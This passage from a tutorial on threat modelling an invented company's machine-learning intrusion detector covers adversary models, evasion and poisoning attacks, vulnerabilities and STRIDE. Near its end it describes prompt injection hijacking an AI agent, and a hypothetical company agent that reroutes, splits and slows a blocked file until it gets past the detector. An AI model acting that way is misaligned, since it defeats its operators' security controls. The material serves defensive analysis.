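A diagram that shows the deployed model as a single box leaves out most of what an attacker could reach, and the wrong symbol for the model can hide further threats. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* criticises Alatwi and Morisset's 2022 paper for drawing the deployed model as an external entity. STRIDE checks external entities only for spoofing and repudiation, so a team using such a diagram would not be prompted to ask whether somebody could alter or steal the model. Alatwi's later thesis avoids this problem by describing the machine-learning components as processes.

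The healthcare study draws its model store as a data store because the model store answers requests much as a database does. One of the four experts who reviewed the diagram suggested separate stores for the deployed model and the older ones. Separate stores would suit the invented detector, because its retired models are also worth stealing but may get less protection.

Teams can also forget retraining, because a diagram of the live system looks complete without it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) includes retraining as an optional last phase of the pipeline and lists poisoning as the attack on it. In the invented detector, retraining also turns missed attacks into examples of harmless traffic. The rule that every data store needs a reader will catch the omission, because only retraining reads the labelled flows.

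Sensors are the easiest part to trust by mistake, because the company owns them and may keep them in a locked room. But a sensor is the first program to handle every packet, including packets built to exploit a bug in it. Even a sensor that works perfectly records traffic that the sender designed. Signing those records would prove where they came from, but not that the traffic was harmless. Research offers limited help here. Xiong and colleagues list an attack on raw data collection, but most of the work they reviewed concerns poisoning, evasion, model stealing and attacks on the learning algorithm.

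The team should also mark which traffic the sensor doesn't cover. If the only sensor is at the company's internet connection, it records nothing when an infected office machine attacks the one next to it. The attacker then gets past the detector without disguising anything.

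## Step three: describing the adversary

In the third step, the team decides which attackers to plan for and records its assumptions about each one in an adversary model. A stranger on the internet and the company's own data scientist can do very different things with the same attack surface. Later steps depend on the adversary model, because an attack that requires a copy of the machine-learning model is only a threat if somebody can get one.

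### Four things to state

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goal. Knowledge covers what attackers can find out, and capabilities cover what they can alter. A company should also state who the attackers are and where they start from, since their position largely determines what they can learn and change. For the invented detector, the most important adversary might look like this (the details are illustrative):

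- **Identity and position.** A criminal group has taken over one office laptop. Its members are outsiders, but they can send traffic from inside the network.
- **Goal.** They want to copy customer records out of the network over several weeks without anyone noticing.
- **Knowledge.** They know that the company automatically blocks suspicious connections, and they can guess some of the features that the detector uses.
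- **Capability.** They can send any traffic they like from the laptop, but they can't open the flow store, the model store or the analysts' tools.

Apruzzese and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls a device inside the network and wants to stay unnoticed. The team should write separate entries for two other positions: an outsider who can only send traffic to the company's public website, and an insider with legitimate access, such as the data scientist. If the team merged all three into one adversary, it would be planning for somebody with the scientist's knowledge and the criminals' motives. The criminals could get that knowledge by bribing the scientist, but the team should record that as a separate assumption.

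An attacker's identity also suggests their budget and patience. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh costs against benefits. A group that can sell customer records may spend weeks studying the detector, while a student who just wants to boast probably won't.

### Sorting attacks by what they do

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by three properties:

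- **Influence.** A *causative* attack changes the training data and, through it, the model. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and works by sending inputs to the finished model.
- **Security violation.** An *integrity* attack gets malicious items classified as normal. An *availability* attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. A *privacy* attack extracts confidential information.
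- **Specificity.** A *targeted* attack aims at one item or a few, while an *indiscriminate* attacker is happy with almost any error. Many attacks fall somewhere in between.

They also describe the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$, and the attacker chooses a way to corrupt the training data, $A_{\text{train}}$, and a way to corrupt the data that the finished model sees, $A_{\text{eval}}$. The model is then

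$$f = H\big(A_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{train}})\big)$$

and the attacker wants $f$ to make particular errors on $A_{\text{eval}}(D_{\text{eval}})$. In an exploratory attack, $A_{\text{train}}$ changes nothing.

The criminal group's attempt to evade the invented detector is an exploratory integrity attack. But retraining turns this week's $A_{\text{eval}}$ into part of next week's $A_{\text{train}}$, so an exploratory attack can become causative even if the group never planned it.

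Availability attacks can also help an attacker whose real goal is to get something past a filter. Huang and colleagues tested one on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores the words in an email. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary, and once the filter has learned from them, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam. The user loses so much legitimate mail that they are likely to switch the filter off and then see the attacker's advertisements. At the invented company, a flood of false alarms would give the lead analyst a good reason to raise the alert threshold, which would let more malicious traffic through.

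A system that acts on its own verdicts gives attackers another reason to cause false alarms. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, warn that a false alarm could make a security system delete important data. Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack on Autograph, a program that learned rules for blocking worms (self-spreading malicious programs). Autograph looked for machines that behaved as if infected, then derived blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker's machine scanned the network to look infected and then sent packets resembling legitimate traffic, so Autograph learned to block legitimate traffic. The invented detector also blocks connections automatically, so the team should include an adversary whose goal is to get someone else's connections blocked.

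The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a newer taxonomy, AI 100-2. In its March 2025 edition, NIST (2025) keeps the three kinds of harm but gives much more detail about what attackers control:

| Question | Huang and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| When does the attack take place? | Causative attacks affect training, exploratory attacks don't | Training stage or deployment stage |
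| What harm does it do? | Integrity, availability, privacy | The same three, plus misuse for generative models |
| How narrow is the aim? | A scale from targeted to indiscriminate | No separate scale, but some attacks have names such as "targeted poisoning" |
| What does the attacker control? | Training data, or inputs to the finished model | Training data, labels, test inputs, the model, source code, queries |
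| What does the attacker know? | Separate degrees of knowledge about the algorithm, features and data | White box, grey box or black box |

Generative models produce content such as text or images, and "misuse" here means getting around the owner's restrictions on their outputs.

The longer list of controls makes supply-chain attacks easier to describe. Tampering with a training library falls under source code control, and replacing a model file falls under model control. Neither fits easily into the older scheme, where a causative attack works through the training data. But the availability attacks that NIST describes are mostly poisoning attacks and energy-latency attacks, and the latter waste a model's time and computing power. Exhausting the analysts with harmless traffic is neither kind of attack, so a team working only from NIST's attack classes could miss it.

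Control over labels also works differently in the invented detector. In what NIST calls a *clean-label* attack, the attacker supplies training examples but can't choose their labels. The criminal group can't choose labels either, but the company's automatic labelling helps it. Huang and colleagues note that outsiders can usually add only malicious examples to the training data, but here they can also add examples labelled harmless.

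### White, grey and black boxes

Researchers often summarise an attacker's knowledge with a colour. In NIST's definitions, a *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture (its internal structure) and the settings fixed before training. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and see its predictions. A *grey-box* attacker is anywhere in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the features but not the training data.

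Labels such as black-box and grey-box are convenient but too vague for a threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues define a black-box attacker as someone who has no information about the detector but can query it. The attacker they consider most realistic knows some of the features and gets no feedback. This attacker may be worse off because they can't test anything, even though grey-box sounds stronger than black-box. The labels mix up what attackers know with what they can try, so the team should record these separately.

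### Five elements of power

Apruzzese and colleagues do this by dividing an attacker's power over a network intrusion detector into five elements:

- **Training data:** whether the attacker can read it, write to it, or neither.
- **Feature set:** how many of the model's features the attacker knows.
- **Detection model:** how much the attacker knows about the trained model itself.
- **Oracle:** whether the attacker can learn the detector's verdicts on inputs of their choice, and how often.
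- **Manipulation depth:** whether the attacker changes real traffic, which is the *problem space*, or the numbers computed from it, the *feature space*.

For the invented company, the team might fill them in as follows. All entries are illustrative.

| Element | Outsider with no foothold | Criminal group with one laptop | Disloyal data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can add flows through the public website | Can add flows from the laptop | Can read and write |
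| Feature set | Partial, by guessing | Partial, by guessing | Full |
| Detection model | None | None | Full |
| Oracle | Limited: sees which of its connections survive | Limited: about 20 tries a day | Unlimited, on a private copy |
| Manipulation depth | Traffic only | Traffic only | Features too, through the rescaling constants |

The entries for the feature set are "partial" because detectors often use similar features, so an expert can guess some of them. Partial knowledge can be enough to weaken a detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which the attacker knew some features but had no access to the training data and got no feedback. The researchers reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70% by changing the contents of their packets. When the team ranks the threats, it also considers whether such changes leave the traffic working as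 the attacker intended.

The insider differs from everybody else in manipulation depth. An outsider who wants to increase the connection duration given to the model has to keep a real connection open for longer. Only someone with access to the software that computes the features could change the duration value directly.

Apruzzese and colleagues would question the table's first row. They accept that an intruder's traffic may enter the training data when a company retrains its detector. But they consider this kind of poisoning infeasible for someone who can't read the training set, because they can't confirm that the company used the samples.

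Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that attackers can succeed without confirmation. The attackers in the experiments added junk traffic to a large network during the week when a detector was learning its normal traffic volumes. One kind of attacker could see only the traffic on the link where they added the junk. This attacker increased average traffic by 10%, which raised the share of later attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. In a slower version, the attacker added more junk each week. When the amount grew by 5% a week, misses rose significantly within a few weeks, even though the researchers removed everything the previous week's detector had flagged.

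Those figures don't apply to the invented detector, which learns from labelled flows. But the experiments do show that an attacker can influence a model without reading its training data, so it makes sense to list the criminal group in the table as having some write access.

Subtle attacks are less of a concern in the insider column. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that anyone who controls the detector has simpler ways to reach their goals. A disloyal data scientist could install a model that never raises an alert. The scientist could also sell a copy of the current model, which would change the criminal group's entry for the detection model from "none" to "full".

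### What a blocked connection reveals

Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways to use a detector as an oracle. Attackers can buy the same commercial product and test their own copy, break into the detector's logs, or send traffic to a system that blocks what it flags. The invented company trains its own detector, so the first option isn't available, and its logs are well protected. But the detector blocks connections it flags, so the criminal group can try a connection and see whether it gets through.

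Suppose the group risks 20 tries a day (an illustrative figure), which is 4% of the 500 flows that an average machine sends. Before the weekly retraining changes the model, it can make

$$20 \times 7 = 140$$

tries. Grosse and colleagues used earlier literature reviews to count how many queries published attacks need:

| Queries needed | Black-box evasion (11 papers) | Model stealing (40 papers) |
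|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 |

A budget of 140 queries is enough for two of the evasion papers and possibly for some of the next eight. It is too small for most of the model-stealing attacks. NIST reports that recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The group could send that many within a week if it controlled eight machines.

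Results on network detectors are more worrying. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Wu and others, who trained a program to disguise the traffic of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The disguised traffic evaded the detector in almost 80% of cases, and the program needed only dozens of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues think so few queries are unlikely to make security staff investigate the machines by hand. The group's 140 tries would be enough for this attack if it worked equally well on the company's detector.

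The limit of 140 is also less strict than it looks. Consecutive versions of the company's model share most of their training data, so much of what the group learns one week will probably still be true the next. The group may not even need a sophisticated method. The detector misses 5% of malicious flows, so if 20 different attempts each had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one got through would be

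$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a fixed model always produces the same output for the same features. An attacker who repeated one blocked connection 20 times would be blocked every time, but 20 substantially different approaches might give something closer to the calculated result.

The group faces obstacles too. A connection can fail for many reasons, so the attackers have to know when the detector is the cause. Each blocked attempt also raises an alert. The company's 2,000 machines produce about 195 alerts a day, or roughly one per machine every ten days, so a laptop with 20 alerts in a day would stand out if somebody counted alerts by machine. Even if nobody did, the extra alerts would overload the analysts.

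### How much access companies give away

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out whether researchers' assumptions match real systems. They recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities between April and July 2023. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions on topics such as who outside the company could access the data and the model. Of the participants, 201 answered every question and 13.7% worked for cybersecurity companies.

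The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let third parties send queries and see the outputs, but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave them no access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% reported what black-box evasion requires.

Limits on queries tended towards the extremes. About 36% of participants allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range most of the evasion papers assume. The invented company's figure of 140 falls in that range, but it comes from the intruder's fear of discovery rather than from a limit the company set, so a questionnaire about permitted access wouldn't capture it.

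Poisoning research was even further from practice. In an earlier review that Grosse and colleagues used, 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. At the invented company, an intruder would need 22 machines, each sending ten times its normal traffic for 30 days, to supply 10% of the training set. Poisoning can still do harm, since some studies achieve results with less than 3%, but a team should check how much data the attacker controlled before using a paper's success rate.

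The survey has limits. Most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of around 6%. The answers also cover only the access that participants knew about. For example, 71.6% said that outsiders couldn't access their training data. The invented company's data scientist might honestly say the same, although anybody who visits the public website adds flows to the training data. Similarly, 10% of the participants who said their training data was closed to outsiders took more than three-quarters of it from public sources.

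### Worst-case or realistic adversaries

The team can plan for the most powerful attacker imaginable or for the one it expects to face. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems and their defences against the worst case. Stronger attackers have often broken defences that researchers had tested against weaker ones. In one study that NIST cites, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each.

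Details of a system that are meant to stay secret can also leak. Huang and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security shouldn't depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They advise designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that attackers know the encryption algorithm. An attacker who starts with little knowledge may gain more through model extraction.

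The main argument for describing a realistic adversary is that an unrealistic one leads to wasted effort. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that defenders will spend money protecting against attacks that nobody could carry out while neglecting more urgent ones. They also fear that the number of successful attacks in the literature will persuade security teams that no detector that uses a trained model is reliable. Huang and colleagues also warn that assuming an attacker knows the algorithm, features and data makes the threat model overly pessimistic.

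Evidence from real attacks partly supports the realists. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research papers. However, the sample included only pages marked as uncertain, so a more sophisticated page that fooled the detector completely wouldn't have appeared.

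Whether a worst-case assumption is realistic can also depend on where the detector runs. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss a 2016 attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. Anybody could install the browser and test pages against the filter as often as they liked. The researchers behind the attack worked out which features mattered and reduced one page's phishing score from 0.99 to 0.45. Unlimited queries were a realistic assumption for this filter because it ran on users' own computers, but they would be an extreme one for a detector on a company's server.

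The invented company should use a realistic adversary to decide which threats to address first, because it can't give them all equal attention. It should test the chosen defences against a worst-case adversary, because a defence that fails as soon as somebody steals an old model file is fragile. The team should also write down what each assumption about the realistic adversary depends on. For example, "the criminal group doesn't have the model" holds only while every copy is safe, including the retired ones.

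### When software runs the attack

Many judgements about which attacks are realistic depend on how much human effort they take. Apruzzese and colleagues regard slow probing as demanding because it can take days or weeks. They also expect only skilled and highly motivated attackers to buy a commercial detector and reconstruct their target's network around it. An AI system that planned and carried out this work would weaken both assumptions. Software can wait a day between tries while taking up almost none of a person's time, and the person who starts it doesn't need the skills to do the work by hand.

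The program that Wu and others built to disguise botnet traffic is an early and narrow example. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Building it took expertise, but someone with a finished copy could use it without understanding how it worked.

A more capable attacker would still risk attention by making hundreds of attempts from one laptop, and would still have to break into the model store to get the model. The team should therefore lower its estimates of the cost and skill an attack requires, but leave the query budget at 140 per machine. If software also makes it cheaper to take over machines, the total query budget will grow with each machine taken over. Assumptions that depend on a shortage of skilled people are likely to go out of date first, so the team should mark them for regular review.

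AI agents also complicate the question of identity. NIST describes an agent as a system that repeatedly acts on a language model's output and feeds the results back into the model. Hostile instructions on a web page can hijack such an agent when it reads the page. An agent working for the company would then be using an insider's access to pursue an outsider's goal.

An agent could also do harm without any human intending it, so an adversary model that lists only people with bad intentions would be incomplete. Suppose the invented company tells an agent to send a large file to an auditor every night, and the detector blocks the transfer. The agent might try a different port, then split the file into smaller pieces, then send them more slowly until they get through. It would then have probed and evaded the detector, and the successful flows would enter the training data as examples of harmless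 traffic. Potter's pattern for threats includes a motivation, which the team could write here as "because getting past the block completes its task".

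## Step four: telling vulnerabilities from threats

In the fourth step, the team combines the assets, the attack surface and the adversary model to work out what could go wrong. The team produces a list of vulnerabilities and a list of threats, which people often mix up. A company can repair its own software but can't do much about a criminal group's plans, and a mixed list doesn't show which entries the company can change.

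### Vulnerability, threat, attack and risk

A common source of definitions is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30. NIST also keeps an online glossary that collects wordings from this guide and many other publications. In plainer language, the usual definitions are:

- **Vulnerability:** a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The threat source may be an attacker, but it may also be a careless employee.
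- **Threat:** a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or other people through an information system, for example by disclosing data or denying service.
- **Attack:** malicious activity that attempts to collect, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or a system's resources.
- **Risk:** a measure of how far a possible event threatens somebody. In NIST's definition, which ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the US defence industry, quotes, it typically depends on the harm the event would do and how likely it is.

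Suppose the server that stores the example detector's models still accepts a default password. The password is a vulnerability. The threat is that a former employee might use it to replace the current model. An attempt to do so would be an attack. The risk depends on how likely he is to try and succeed, and on what the company would lose.

A vulnerability is therefore only one factor in risk. NIST lists threat sources and events, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood as separate factors, and its glossary entry for *risk assessment* mentions both threat analysis and vulnerability analysis. If no adversary could reach the server, the default password would still be a weakness, but it would add little to the company's risk.

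### Where the definitions disagree

NIST's entry for *threat* contains about twenty definitions. Most differ only in detail, but a few refer to different things. One defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is part of what the other definitions call risk. Another defines it as the potential cause of an unwanted incident, which could describe the attacker. If a report calls the threat from evasion "high", a reader can't tell whether evasion is likely, whether it would do great harm, or whether the people who might try it are very capable.

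The most common definition of a threat is also problematic because it covers any "circumstance or event" that could cause harm, which includes vulnerabilities such as a default password. Some general introductions to threat modelling list structural vulnerabilities and missing safeguards as examples of threats.

Definitions of "vulnerability" vary too. NIST's *vulnerability* entry cites SP 800-30 for two definitions, one of which covers only a *known* weakness. That is too narrow for threat modelling, where the team is looking for weaknesses nobody has noticed. Another definition in the entry covers only errors, flaws and mistakes in software, which would exclude weaknesses in software that works as its designers intended.

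CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the response to newly found vulnerabilities, uses a broader definition. Its *Vulnerability* page defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The causes can include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. This definition suits trained models well, because a detector can learn the wrong thing even when every part of it works as designed.

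The SP 800-30 definition of "attack" covers attempts, but another definition in NIST's *attack* entry covers only "the realization of some specific threat" that has an effect on the system. The invented detector blocks 95 malicious connections a day. All 95 are attacks under the first definition, but many may not be under the second, so two security teams could report very different numbers for the same day.

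### A test with two questions

A team can sort most of its entries by asking two questions:

1. Would this still exist if there were no attackers? If so, and if it is a weakness, it is a vulnerability.
2. Does stating it require an actor and an event? If so, it is a threat.

The condition in the first question matters because plenty of harmless things exist without attackers, including the company's public website. NIST lists "predisposing conditions" alongside vulnerabilities as risk factors. The term is useful for facts that make harm more likely but that the company has to accept. For a detector, one such fact is that outsiders write the traffic it monitors.

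The test also exposes incomplete entries. "Poisoning" is a technique, not a weakness or an event with an actor. "Theft of an old model" is an event, but the team still has to specify who might steal the model, since a burglar and the data scientist would use different methods. The actor need not be malicious. The company's own AI agent counts if it keeps rerouting a blocked file until the file gets through.

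The hypothetical detector's automatic "harmless" labels are a vulnerability rather than a threat, because the software would write them even if there were no attackers. The corresponding threat is that an intruder slowly trains the detector to accept their traffic, which requires both an intruder and a series of events.

To see how this could happen, suppose a simplified classifier flags a flow if at least 50 of the 100 most similar training flows are labelled "malicious" (all figures in this example are illustrative).

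1. A large transfer to an unfamiliar address has 60 malicious flows among its 100 neighbours, so the system blocks it.
2. The intruder sends somewhat smaller transfers. These have only 45 malicious neighbours, so they get through, and the software labels them harmless.
3. After the weekly retraining, 25 of the smaller transfers are among the 100 nearest neighbours of the large one, where they have displaced 25 older flows. If the older flows had the same mix as the rest, 15 of them were malicious.
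4. The large transfer now has $60 - 15 = 45$ malicious neighbours, and the system lets it through.

The intruder can then repeat the process with a still larger transfer.

### How vulnerabilities and threats combine

The slow-training threat also depends on how the company tests new models. Suppose it tests each one on held-out flows from the same 30 days. Those flows have automatic labels too, so the test counts the intruder's transfers as harmless. A model that has learned to accept them will score better than one that still blocks them. If the company instead tested new models on recordings that analysts had checked, it could notice the change before putting the model into service, provided the recordings included similar traffic.

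The table shows how four threats to the invented detector depend on four of its vulnerabilities. All entries are illustrative.

| Threat | Automatic "harmless" labels | Test data with the same labels | Blocking reveals the verdict | Analysts can review only 200 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder slowly trains the detector to accept large transfers | Needed | Needed | Helps | No effect |
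| An outsider sends masses of traffic in a rare protocol to the public website, so that the detector later accepts it from an infected laptop | Needed | Needed | Helps | No effect |
| The company's own agent reroutes a blocked file until it passes, and so teaches the detector to allow similar transfers | Needed | Needed | Needed | No effect |
| A criminal group causes false alarms so that nobody investigates a real intrusion | No effect | No effect | Helps | Needed |

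Each column shows what the company would gain by removing one vulnerability. Replacing the automatic labels, for example, would stop three of the four threats. Each row shows the company's options against one threat. Slow training needs both the labels and the flawed test, so fixing either would be enough, and a better test is probably cheaper than checking almost a million labels a day. Without the list of vulnerabilities, a team might choose a separate mitigation for each of the first three rows, and without the list of threats, it wouldn't know which vulnerability to fix first.

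"Needed" should mean that the threat fails without the vulnerability, and teams can easily overuse the word. In the simplified classifier, for example, 25 flows were enough for slow training, so it did not need a machine that sends unusually large amounts of traffic, though a team might assume it did.

### Whether a model's sensitivity is a vulnerability

Small, well-chosen changes to the input often change a trained model's output. This sensitivity exists whether or not anyone exploits it, so it passes the first question of the test. People agree much less about whether the weakness lies in the learning algorithm, the product that uses the model, or machine learning in general.

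CERT/CC blames the algorithm. In March 2020 it published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, on models trained by gradient descent, a method that reduces a model's error by adjusting its parameters in many small steps. Notes of this kind usually concern a flaw in particular products, but this one describes "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and names no vendors. If $f(\hat\theta, x)$ is the label that a trained neural network gives to an input $x$, the note claims that an attacker can find another input $x'$ such that

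$$\lVert x' - x \rVert < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat\theta, x') \neq f(\hat\theta, x)$$

In words, the two inputs are less than some distance $\varepsilon$ apart but get different labels. CERT/CC adds that the attacker can choose the new label. Its examples include altered audio that a speech recogniser transcribes as the attacker wishes, and stickers on a closed test road that made a Tesla change lanes.

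$\varepsilon$ can't be arbitrarily small, although CERT/CC calls it "arbitrary". If a network's score changes smoothly and a flow scores well above the alert threshold, a small enough change will leave it there. For a particular detector, the team needs to know how large the change must be and whether a sender can make it without disrupting the connection. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, the effort ranged from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

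Gradient descent can't be the whole explanation either. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, cite earlier work that also fooled decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which normally don't use it. CERT/CC acknowledges that other kinds of model have weaknesses but limits its note to models trained by gradient descent. A company whose detector uses decision trees could therefore read the note and wrongly conclude that it was safe. The note's severity score is 0 because CERT/CC left every component of the score blank, but the company could also take it to mean that the problem is harmless.

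MITRE instead places the weakness in the product. Its Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, includes CWE-1039, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*. This entry applies to a product that relies on a mechanism such as machine learning to recognise things but doesn't properly detect or handle inputs altered to mislead it. The technologies it covers include automated cyber defence. Until April 2025 the title began with "Automated Recognition Mechanism", and the new word order puts more emphasis on the handling.

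An entry in this catalogue is not yet a vulnerability. NIST's entry for *weakness* includes MITRE's definition of the term as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. For CWE-1039, MITRE describes those circumstances as security-critical decisions that depend on the classification. A model that sorts holiday photographs may be just as sensitive as the invented detector, but its mistakes don't let anyone into a network.

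GCVE's public vulnerability database lists a 2023 vulnerability in several Cisco products under CWE-1039, because a remote attacker could bypass the policies of Snort, their intrusion detection engine. The example is of limited use for trained models, since Snort is best known for detecting intrusions with written rules. MITRE asks people to look carefully for the original mistake before they file a vulnerability under CWE-1039.

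Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, trace the problem to "inherent limitations" of the algorithms and call the result a *logical vulnerability* to distinguish it from an ordinary software bug. Their ontology, a scheme of concepts and their relations, follows NIST's. In this scheme, an attacker has capabilities, a threat exploits a vulnerability of an asset, and an attack technique is the act or method that violates the system's security policy.

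For attacks on trained models, however, they define vulnerability as "the inherent ability to systematically manipulate the input to the ML model". This sounds more like an attacker's capability than a weakness of the system, and their ontology already has a separate place for capabilities. Anybody who can send traffic past a detector can manipulate its input, so under this definition every detector has the same vulnerability and no company can remove it. A more useful entry for the invented detector would be: "A sender can change the size and timing of a transfer enough to alter the verdict without breaking the transfer."

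The distinction between bugs and logical vulnerabilities is worth keeping. Bitton and colleagues note that MulVAL, a tool that works out possible routes through a network, describes a machine by its software, services, file permissions and connections. It treats a file of training data like any other file, even though altering it can influence decisions far beyond that machine. But ordinary bugs can do more damage than clever inputs. *Summoning Demons*, a paper on exploitable bugs in machine-learning software, explains that a memory error could let an adversary corrupt all the features a program is processing, including those from other people's data. A bug like that belongs in the list as a separate entry, because a software update can remove it but retraining can't.

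Where the team places the weakness affects which mitigations it considers:

- If it blames the algorithm, it will probably change how the model learns. CERT/CC knows of no specific practical solution, but recommends adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data and makes attacks harder without ruling them out.
- If it blames the product, it will look at what surrounds the model. MITRE suggests consulting several models and passing uncertain cases to a person. The invented company could do little of the latter, because its analysts have time for only about five more alerts a day.
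- If it treats sensitivity as a limit of learning, it will assume that some traffic will always get past the detector and protect the customer records in other ways, for example by restricting which machines can open them.

The third attitude is the safest basis for designing the rest of the network, but it can become an excuse not to test the model. Even if no model is immune, some are harder to fool than others. CERT/CC also recommends layers of protection around the model, particularly for cybersecurity tools, which routinely receive hostile input. The team should therefore record the sensitivity as a vulnerability of its own detector, state how large a change is enough to fool it, and consider all three kinds of mitigation.

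### When the vulnerability is a missing control

Alatwi's attack tree is meant for weaknesses of the learning algorithms. A table of its 22 attacks lists the vulnerability behind each, and every entry begins with "Lack of". She attributes nine attacks, including model extraction and two kinds of evasion, to "Lack of proper query controls", and ten to a lack of proper access controls. She attributes the other three to a lack of such things as penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws.

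These entries list missing defences and omit the model's own weaknesses. For white-box evasion, the table lists a lack of access controls and secure development. Better access controls might keep the model secret, but it would still misclassify the same traffic. Alatwi's text is sometimes more informative than her table. She explains there that membership inference works because models give more confident scores to their own training data, which is a weakness of the model, while the table lists only the lack of query controls.

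In Alatwi's defence, NIST's definition explicitly includes weaknesses in internal controls and security procedures. A missing control also passes the first question of the test, since a company without access controls lacks them whether or not anyone attacks. Because finding every flaw in a network is very hard, some security assessors deliberately assume that flaws exist and check which controls are in place. Alatwi also says that her assessment focuses on areas such as authentication, access controls and system configuration. However, her general definition of a vulnerability, a weakness within the asset, is narrower than NIST's.

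Missing controls are legitimate entries, but a list that contains nothing else determines the mitigations before the fifth step. If the vulnerability is "lack of X", the obvious mitigation is X, and the team has no reason to compare it with alternatives. The table below pairs three of Alatwi's entries with descriptions of the weakness in the invented detector (the last column is illustrative).

| Attack | Vulnerability in Alatwi's table | Weakness in the invented detector |
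|---|---|---|
| Adaptive evasion, in which the attacker learns from each response | Lack of proper query controls | Changes in a transfer's size and timing can alter the verdict without spoiling the transfer |
| Label manipulation | Lack of proper access controls, data encryption and secure development | Software labels unflagged flows harmless without any evidence |
| Membership inference | Lack of proper query controls | The model gives more confident scores to flows from its training data |

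Alatwi's entry for adaptive evasion leads to a useful mitigation. Every connection to the detector is a query, so the company can't limit queries without limiting traffic. However, it could disconnect any machine that has five blocked connections in a day. With about 100 false alarms a day spread over 2,000 machines, this would rarely affect an uncompromised one. But an intruder who stole a retired model could practise on it in private and might need only one attempt on the real network. The limit would then achieve nothing, and only an entry about the model's sensitivity would have prompted the team to prepare for such an attack.

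With label manipulation, the team would be wrong to focus on missing controls such as encryption and passwords, because they wouldn't stop the company's own software from writing false labels. If the team records the automatic labels as the weakness, it will look for ways to check them. Only five of the 999,805 unflagged flows each day are malicious, and the analysts could check about five flows a day, so random checks would find a malicious one about once in 110 years. The analysts would have to choose which flows to check, for example by concentrating on unusually large transfers.

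Membership inference is a smaller problem for this company because outsiders never see the detector's scores. The entry should still record that the scores reveal which records were in the training data to anyone who sees them, so that the team knows about the exposure if the company later shares scores with a supplier.

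## Step four: finding the threats with STRIDE and attack trees

Hernan and colleagues warn that if a team simply asks what could go wrong, its list will contain only what people know and happen to remember that day. Two standard tools make the search more systematic. STRIDE is a checklist that the team applies to each part of the data flow diagram. An attack tree starts with something an attacker wants and works backwards to the ways of getting it.

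### The six categories of STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, and each kind violates one property of a secure system:

| Threat | What happens | Property it violates |
|---|---|---|
| **S**poofing | Somebody pretends to be another person or program | Authenticity |
| **T**ampering | Somebody changes data or software without permission | Integrity |
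| **R**epudiation | Somebody does something and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation |
| **I**nformation disclosure | Somebody reads what they shouldn't | Confidentiality |
| **D**enial of service | Somebody stops the system from working when people need it | Availability |
| **E**levation of privilege | Somebody gains rights they shouldn't have | Authorisation |

Some categories make no sense for some elements of a diagram. An arrow has no identity to steal, for example, so spoofing doesn't apply to it. Hernan and colleagues match them as follows:

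| Element | Categories to check |
|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

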